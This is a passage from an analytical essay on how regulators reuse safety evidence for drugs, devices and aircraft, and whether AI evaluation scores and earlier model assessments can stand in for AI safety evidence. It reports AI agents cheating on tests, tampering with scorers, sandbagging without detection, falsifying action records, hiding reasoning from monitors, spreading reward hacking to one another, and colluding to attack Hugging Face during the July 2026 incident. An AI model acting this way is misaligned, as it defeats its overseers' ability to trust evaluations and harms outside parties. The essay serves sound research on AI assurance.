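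The first platform designation lasted less than seven weeks. The FDA granted it on 2 June 2025 for the virus that carries Sarepta's muscular dystrophy gene therapies into cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta LGMD trials all hit by FDA hold*. By 18 July, a patient who had received an experimental therapy with the same type of virus had died, apparently of acute liver failure, as had two teenagers treated with Elevidys. The FDA revoked the designation and halted the company's trials for another form of the disease. BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway's future is uncertain* (2025) noted that the agency had granted no other platform designations. Precigen (2026) has since announced a designation for its AdenoVerse platform.

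The FDA was applying the argument for reuse to evidence of harm. If two therapies are similar enough to share evidence of safety, a death linked to one is also evidence about the risks of the other. A shared platform therefore speeds up the discovery of some dangers, but one hidden fault can affect every drug built on it.

### Devices that resemble older devices

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and the manufacturer provides data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Often the manufacturer needs only laboratory tests to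 show this.

The alternative for high-risk devices is premarket approval, which requires clinical data and can take much longer. DePuy submitted its ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turns in a metal cup, under 510(k) in April 2008, and the FDA cleared it in less than three months without a clinical study. The Birmingham hip, another metal-on-metal design, had no suitable predicate, so it needed premarket approval, which took about two years.

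The ASR XL's metal surfaces shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace many of the implants. By September 2008, two months after the FDA's decision, the Australian joint registry was reporting an unusually high rate of repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the implants needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

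*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain ended with devices that were on sale before the 1976 law and that the FDA had never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Surgeons had abandoned several early metal-on-metal hips because of high failure rates. Reusing safety evidence depends on the original product having been shown to be safe, and nobody had shown that here. A company could even use a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA or a court had acted against it.

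DePuy had also relied on different predicates for different features, including the metal joint and the large ball. Even if each feature is safe in the device it comes from, the combination may not be. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reported that more than 500,000 American patients had received metal-on-metal hips of various makes.

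In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg argued that high-risk devices should go through randomized trials. A short trial would not have caught every bad design. A review, *Metal-on-metal hip implants*, found that for about the first three years, metal-on-metal hips in general needed replacing no more often than other kinds. The ASR hip stood out sooner, with a replacement rate of 7.5% within three years, against a British benchmark of about 1% a year, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. A trial with about 400 patients in each group would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7.5% and the benchmark's 3% over three years. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

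### How small differences add up

A chain of comparisons can go wrong even if the first device was safe and every comparison is accurate. Suppose that a reviewer accepts a new device if an important dimension, such as the diameter of a hip implant's ball, is no more than 5% larger than in its predicate. Each new model uses the previous one as its predicate and takes the full 5%. After ten models the dimension has grown by a factor of

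1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If each successor is 5% larger than the one before, the tenth is 63% larger than the original, although no reviewer saw a difference of more than 5%. If the changes went up and down at random, they would partly cancel, and the typical total change would be about 17%. But competition often pushes successive designs in the same direction, towards more power, less weight or larger parts.

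Confidence also falls as the chain of equivalence judgements gets longer. If each of ten judgements has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for this kind of drift in the chain of earlier devices behind the clearance of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. They found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including ordinary endoscopes, cryosurgery units and equipment classed with operating tables. A change of category suggests new technology or a new use, though it doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. An earlier study they cite examined the predicates of robotic surgical systems and found that only 7.3% of the clearances included clinical data and 27.9% included no supporting data.

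Comparing each new product with the original, instead of its immediate predecessor, keeps small changes from adding up without review. If the limit is 5%, a second increase of 5% would bring the total to about 10%, and the reviewer would ask for new evidence. Generic drugs mostly avoid this drift because manufacturers normally compare their products with the original brand, not another generic. The method works only if somebody tested the original properly. It also slows improvement, because a design that has gradually become safer will also exceed the limit and need new evidence.

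### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer that often updates a product can save time by asking the regulator to approve a plan for future changes. The FDA accepts protocols that set out how a company will show that a drug is still comparable after a manufacturing change. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve similar plans for medical devices.

A device plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the possible effects on safety. For example, the maker of software that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each version to detect at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of test scans, without raising more false alarms than before. If a version passes, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan goes through the usual procedure.

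The company still has to test each version, but the plan saves time because the FDA reviews the method once instead of reviewing every update. This works best when both the change and the ways it could go wrong are predictable. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same scans, it may do well on those scans but badly on new patients, so they need new scans for testing. To limit drift, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one changed later under the plan.

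### Accepting another authority's decision

An authority can also reuse a foreign counterpart's findings about the same product. The main questions are then whether the other authority applied a similar standard and did the work well, and whether people will use the product in similar conditions.

Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European aviation authorities rely on much of each other's certification work and focus their own reviews on selected areas, such as novel features or differences between their rules. The FDA and European drug regulators recognise each other's factory inspections, so companies avoid duplicate visits and inspectors can go elsewhere. Britain goes further for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved. It aims to decide straightforward cases within 60 days, compared with the legal limit of 210 days for an ordinary application.

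Recognition, where one authority accepts another's approval, shortens only the review, because the company still has to produce the evidence for the first authority. It also removes an independent check. If two authorities each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the second accepts the first one's decision, the chance stays at 10%. After the 737 MAX crashes, European authorities reviewed the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the FAA's review, and let it fly again about two months after the FAA did.

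News of an approval also reaches other regulators more easily than news of a refusal. DePuy sold a related implant, the ASR resurfacing system, in Britain from 2003. When it sought premarket approval in the United States, the FDA told it in a confidential letter in August 2009 that the evidence of safety and effectiveness was inadequate. The company had no legal duty to tell regulators elsewhere, and British surgeons could keep implanting the device until DePuy withdrew it a year later.

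## Could an early measurement stand in for the safety of an AI model?

When a developer decides whether to release a new AI model, nobody has yet used it outside the company. Most of the evidence is evaluation scores, which testers can collect quickly. If those scores predicted how much harm the model would do, they could serve as a surrogate endpoint, and assurance could keep pace with models released months apart.

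### From a test score to harm

For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a clinical endpoint is harm to people over a given amount of use, such as lost money, destroyed data, injuries or deaths. The model's conduct in use, meaning what it does when real users give it real work, comes between its test score and that harm.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The score is the share of test runs in which an agent does something like this. The conduct is how often it deletes the wrong files at a customer's office. The harm is the work that people lose, which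 also depends on whether the customer kept backups and what the agent had permission to delete.

An AI model's behavior in use resembles an intermediate clinical endpoint in a drug trial. People can observe it directly and much sooner than a disaster, and an agent that oversteps its permissions is a problem for its user even if it does no lasting damage.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

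Some evaluations measure what a model can do when it tries, and others measure what it tends to do without being told. A model can be very capable of causing harm and still rarely misbehave in tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a capability test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Yet in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models.

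AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how much it cheated in AISI's cyber evaluations. Every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI thinks the details of each model's training have a large influence on how much it cheats.

The two kinds of measurement also apply to different harms. If a criminal uses a model, the criminal supplies the intention, so evaluators need to measure how much the model adds to the criminal's abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. If nobody intends harm, evaluators need to measure what the model tends to do.

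A capability score is most reassuring when it is low, because a model that can't carry out an attack won't do so by accident or on request. But the low score has to reflect the model's real ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. A model that fails alone may also succeed in a group. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's network, but in July 2026 agents running on it were part of a group that broke into a real company.

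### An argument in four premises

Someone who wants to certify a model because it rarely cheats in tests, or because of any similar score, needs to show that:

1. The score predicts the model's conduct in use.
2. It still does so after developers have trained models to score better.
3. It still does so when the model recognises that it is in a test.
4. The conduct it predicts includes the harms that matter.

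If any of these premises is false, a dangerous model can get a good score. The second premise is close to Prentice's independence condition for drugs. It requires that, among models with the same score, those trained to do well on the test behave no worse in use than the others.

### Do scores predict conduct in use?

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, so a rude answer and a dangerous one may count the same. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity. In 68%, the tester sent the model a single message and judged the reply, although people use models in long conversations and on tasks with many steps.

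Yu and colleagues also calculated that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use. In a simplified example, half the questions in a benchmark are of a kind that comes up in 1,000 of every million real conversations, and the other half are of a kind that comes up in only 100. Model A fails 10% of the common kind and none of the rare kind, while model B fails none of the common kind and 10% of the rare kind. Both fail 5% of the benchmark, but in a million conversations A fails 100 times and B fails ten times.

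Gray Swan's cheating test is closer to real work. It puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The tracker, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these results from December 2026, among others:

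| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can distinguish the model from Grok 4.7, but perhaps not from Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

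Some evidence suggests that cheating in tests may predict worse conduct elsewhere. Cawley (2026) quotes a claim to that effect in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In a drug regulator's terms, this might make the cheating rate a "reasonably likely" surrogate. But this evidence doesn't show how much safer a model with a cheating rate of 4% is than one with a rate of 8%.

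The ranking of models can also depend on the test. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cybersecurity evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that these attacks included creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions.

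Both results may be right, since GPT-6 Astra could be safer than its predecessor in ordinary coding and more dangerous in a hacking exercise. A certifier would then need a different score for each use, much as a drug needs separate evidence for each disease.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how the agents around it behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If customers run agents in teams, a score from testing agents alone could greatly overstate their safety.

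### Does the prediction survive training?

A developer that gets a bad score will usually change the training and test again. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of test runs and 20% of real tasks. The developer trains it on scenarios like those in the test, and its cheating rate in the test falls to 1%. The rate in real tasks may also fall to about 1% if the agent has learned not to cheat, but it might still be 15% if the agent has learned only to avoid the cheats that the test detects. The test result would be 1% in both cases. The heart drugs in the CAST trial were a more extreme example, because they suppressed the extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

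Scores can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. A developer could then present a more capable model as a safer one.

Testers can check for these problems by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages and differed considerably from those in its training. This is fairly good evidence that its resistance to jailbreaks extends to new attacks. OpenAI was more cautious about its tests of the model's own conduct, adding in a revision of the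 system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a model can't memorise them, but a developer can still read about the test and train its model on similar scenarios. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a way to study a related problem. It plants opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. Researchers can then warn the agent about some cheats and see whether it also avoids those the warning didn't mention.

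### What if the model recognises the test?

Unlike a patient's cholesterol level in a drug trial, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". It looks for this in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces while it works. Metagaming doesn't invalidate a test unless the model acts on that reasoning in a way that changes what the result means, for instance by behaving well only because it expects a grade.

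A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that in one contrived test, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the cases. It also argues that a more capable model might recognise more tests while writing about it less. Nobody can confirm that from the chain of thought alone, but it is hard to dismiss because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When testers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

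Testers can make tests harder to recognise. In late 2025, researchers asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, and the models did little better than chance. Current models are much more capable, so that result may no longer hold. Testers also have many records of ordinary coding to imitate but few of a model with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so simulations of such an opportunity are more likely to look artificial.

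A model can make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as part of a test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an AISI report on an evaluation in late July 2026. In 122 runs of two cyber challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. AISI was unsure how far the model realised that the people were real. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

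### The July 2026 incident

Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had caused a much larger incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

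On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

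The agents soon found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also use the record of their actions to check how they had done it. Many therefore worked together on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, hoping to find records from other runs of the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

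The incident gives reason to doubt the evidence that evaluations produce. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsified passages. Testers who rely on such records need to store them where the agents can't reach them. The incident doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work, because impossible tasks and a persistent experimental model made it unusual. But it damaged an outside company during a test that was supposed to be contained.

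### Does the score cover the harms that matter?

A developer could know exactly how often its model cheats and still know little about other dangers. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk they test:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New forms of risks that researchers already expect | 33 (16%) |
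| Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 (2%) |
| Entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 (1%) |

Drug trials have a similar weakness, since a surrogate measurement that tracks how a drug is expected to help can't reveal harm the drug causes in other ways. In AI, a test that gives one agent a known opportunity to cheat would not have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company.

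Rare harms are also hard to catch in testing. By the rule of three, an agent that completes 3,000 varied test runs without a serious failure could still have up to 1,000 serious failures a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks daily.

### How to validate an AI surrogate

AI researchers could adapt trial-level validation, which pools many drug trials. They would compare pairs of versions of the same model that differ in one respect, such as extra training against cheating. The developer would randomly assign users to the two versions in each pair, and researchers would measure how much the versions differ in their scores and in their rates of harmful incidents. Each pair would count as one trial, and R² across the pairs would measure how well differences in score predict differences in harm.

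Comparing scores and incidents across different developers' models would be easier but less informative. A careful developer might produce models with good scores and also attract careful customers who keep backups. Good scores would then correlate with less harm even if what they measure didn't reduce that harm, like the blood marker in the earlier example that was associated with severe disease but didn't cause death.

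The study would need many pairs from several developers, with changes that move the score by different amounts. Warnings like those in Efroni's tests are an easy way to move the score, but changes to training would be more relevant because developers usually improve their scores that way.

Showing that an early score predicts safety would also require incident data from someone other than the developer, who benefits if the score looks reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is an early attempt to collect such data. It contains 3,607 public reports from users who said their agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, but nobody has verified the reports. Counting them can't show which model is safest, because a popular model can attract more reports than an obscure one even if it misbehaves less often. Researchers would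 need to know how many tasks each model performed and how many went wrong.

Investigators need more detail about serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they should establish, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether particular training caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

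AI researchers could validate a surrogate for common harms faster than drug researchers can. If one task in 100,000 causes an incident and customers give the model ten million tasks a week, about 100 incidents will occur each week, so validation could take months rather than years. Researchers could never collect enough cases of catastrophe to do the same. They would have to validate the surrogate against smaller incidents and assume that it also predicts catastrophes.

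Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to avoid running a slow human study for every new model. Researchers would use past studies to estimate how benchmark scores relate to a model's effect on people's ability to do harm, then predict that effect for new models from their scores. They would still run human studies as spot checks, or when a prediction was worrying. Because testing real attacks would be unethical, they would also use harmless substitute tasks, and rely on one only if it predicted performance on similar tasks with an R² above, for example, 0.25. That may be enough to choose tasks for further study, but it is a low threshold for certification, since it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, well below what German drug assessors ask for.

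### How few models limit the conclusion

Suppose that researchers have results for eight models and find a correlation of 0.9 between cheating in tests and incidents in use. To see how uncertain this is, they can convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] ≈ 1.47

With n models, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.45 for eight models. The 95% confidence interval for z runs from about 0.60 to 2.35, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.53 and 0.98. The score could account for anywhere from 28% of the variation in incidents to nearly all of it.

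| Models | 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09–0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53–0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76–0.96 |
| 86 | 0.85–0.93 |

The German rule requires a lower limit above 0.85. Even with such a high correlation, meeting it would take about 86 models, and Gray Swan has tested 20 for cheating. Models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so 20 models may provide no more information than fewer unrelated ones. A developer could produce dozens of versions of one model for a study, but the result might hold only for that developer's methods.

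Using more scores can make the problem worse. Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks. If researchers used 17 scores in an ordinary regression to predict incidents across 20 models, the regression would account for 89% of the variation on average, even if every score were a random number. A regression on random scores would fit those 20 models closely but wouldn't help predict incidents for another model.

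Waiting for more models doesn't fully solve this, because the older ones become less relevant. Progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in colorectal cancer as treatments changed, and AI training methods change much faster.

### Using an imperfect score to reject models

An evaluation can be useful even if it detects only some dangerous models. Suppose 20 of 100 models are too dangerous to release, and an evaluation flags 12 of those 20 and four of the 80 safe ones.

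| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Pass the test | 8 | 76 | 10% |

Failing the test is a good reason to hold a model back, since three-quarters of the models that fail are dangerous. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because it only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 10%. The test also saves time, because testers can run it first and reserve longer studies for the 84 models that pass.

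Yu and colleagues similarly suggest treating the failure rate in a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in use and adding a safety margin for what the benchmark leaves out. This works only if the test resembles ordinary use. Many safety tests deliberately use difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that error rates in some of its own tests are not representative of normal traffic. A high failure rate in such a test may be a reason to investigate a model rather than reject it outright.

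The benefit also depends on what developers do after a failure. If they retrain the 16 failed models until every one passes, and the training changes only the models' behaviour in the test, all 100 models will pass and 20 of them will still be dangerous. A certifier can limit this risk by keeping the first result on record and testing the retrained model on scenarios that its developer has never seen.

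## Could safety evidence carry over from one AI model to the next?

A developer that releases a new model every few months already has test results, incident records and a safety argument for the previous one. If some of this evidence also applied to the new model, assurance would take less time. As with drugs and aircraft, the new product would have to resemble the old one in every respect that affects safety, and be used under the same conditions. This is harder to show for an AI model because nobody fully understands why the earlier model behaved as it did.

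Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug approval depends on an identifiable unit, the molecule, and that such a unit is difficult to define for frontier AI. One model can have many versions with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), so it isn't obvious what counts as the same product.

### Four kinds of change

When a developer trains a new model, few of the old test results carry over, because the new model's capabilities and tendencies may be different. Evidence about things outside the model, such as how quickly staff respond to incidents or what customers usually ask for, can still apply.

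Fine-tuning changes a model less, but it can affect behavior unrelated to the new training data. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned version gave harmful or deceptive answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Developers therefore have to repeat behavioral tests after fine-tuning. Evidence that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge is more likely to remain valid, provided the new training data doesn't supply that knowledge.

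Giving a model new tools or instructions doesn't change the model itself, so earlier tests of what it knows still apply, but tests of what it can do may no longer apply. A model that can only write a fraudulent email becomes more dangerous when it can also send one. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the changes that can require a new assessment include additional tools and more computing power while the model works on a task.

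Testers can keep evidence about a model's ability valid for longer by testing the most dangerous set-up first. If the model fails to carry out an attack with the best available tools, fine-tuning meant to bring out its full ability and no safeguards, it will probably also fail with less help. This reasoning doesn't apply to conduct, because a model may behave worse when its tools are restricted, for instance by looking for a way around the restriction.

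When a model is put to a new use, the model and its tools stay the same but the possible harms change. Errors in 1% of summaries matter little when the model summarises film reviews, but a great deal when it summarises lists of a patient's medicines. The measured error rate might carry over if the texts are similar, but the judgement that it is acceptable does not carry over. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the companies that build applications must analyse the hazards, and suggest asking which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

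### The EU's rule for similar models

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has a formal rule for reusing evidence, which applies separately to each large-scale risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer compares its model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.
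- The company relying on it knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. For another developer's model, this means having all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
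- The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that it has increased.

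A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report. Skipping the independent tests probably saves the most time, since under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

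The rule should prevent a long chain of small changes from adding up, as they can with medical devices. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the exemptions apparently can't become the reference for the next one. But a model released before July 2025 can be a reference without ever having had such an assessment, just as American device makers could rely on products that were on sale before the 1976 law.

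The last condition also covers only known differences, so a developer that has done little testing can meet it more easily. The benchmarks can't fully make up for this because they mainly measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model with lower scores could therefore behave worse, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have noticed.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers use the rule. Developers must justify each use to the AI Office, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify. METR (2025) included a section on such models in its template for developers' safety frameworks. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

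### When developers test again

Developers also set their own rules for repeating assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers' safety frameworks set out how and when they will test for dangerous capabilities. Several early frameworks decided when to test using "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in the training method.

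| Framework | When to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (as an aim) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

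After a fivefold increase, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to test again, while Google DeepMind could have waited. These differences suggest the companies chose their numbers by judgement, without data on how much a model can change before old results stop applying. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its number with a description of the changes that matter, including any update that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability and any change in deployment that made the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.

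The Code has a similar list. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example after a serious incident with a similar model. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

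### Training compute as a measure of closeness

Regulators can judge how close a generic drug is to the original by one measure, its concentration in the blood. AI regulators would benefit from a similar measure for comparing models. The amount of computation used in training is an attractive candidate because developers can record it before they run any tests.

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, so it can miss some very capable models (自由時報,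 *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). In June, Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but it wouldn't make compute a better measure of how similar two models are. If a developer doubles the efficiency of its training method, a new model trained with the same amount of compute as the old one may be much more capable, yet appear identical by this measure.

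The EU has the opposite problem with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model poses large-scale risks. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed this threshold, most of them much less advanced than the leading models.

### Other measures of closeness

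Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, takes better training methods into account. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the test settings varied.

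An index built from test results avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that improves the index's estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A regulator could then copy the rule for generic drugs and require the whole confidence interval for the difference between the old and new models' scores to lie within a limit. But because an index is a kind of average, a new model could have the same score as the old one while being worse at translation and better at designing pathogens.

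A separate comparison for each safety claim is therefore more useful than a single measure. Suppose that an old and a new model each cheat in 4% of test runs, and the certifier will accept an increase of up to two percentage points. With n independent runs of each model, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

±1.645 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / n)

With 125 runs of each model, the interval is ±4.1 points, so the new model might cheat twice as often as the old one even though their scores are equal. About 520 runs of each would narrow the interval to ±2 points. The Code doesn't specify how large a "negligible" margin is or how many runs a comparison needs, whereas the FDA sets exact limits for generic drugs.

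Such a comparison is still weaker than bioequivalence. If the new model recognises the test more often than the old one did, it could score the same but behave worse in real use.

### Marking the claims that a change affects

A developer can work out what to retest by dividing its safety case into separate claims and recording what the evidence for each depends on. The Code already requires part of this, since a developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold.

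Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain the software of online shops, and wants to show that the agent won't destroy the shops' data. The company's safety case has five claims. The table shows which claims the company must check again after each of four changes.

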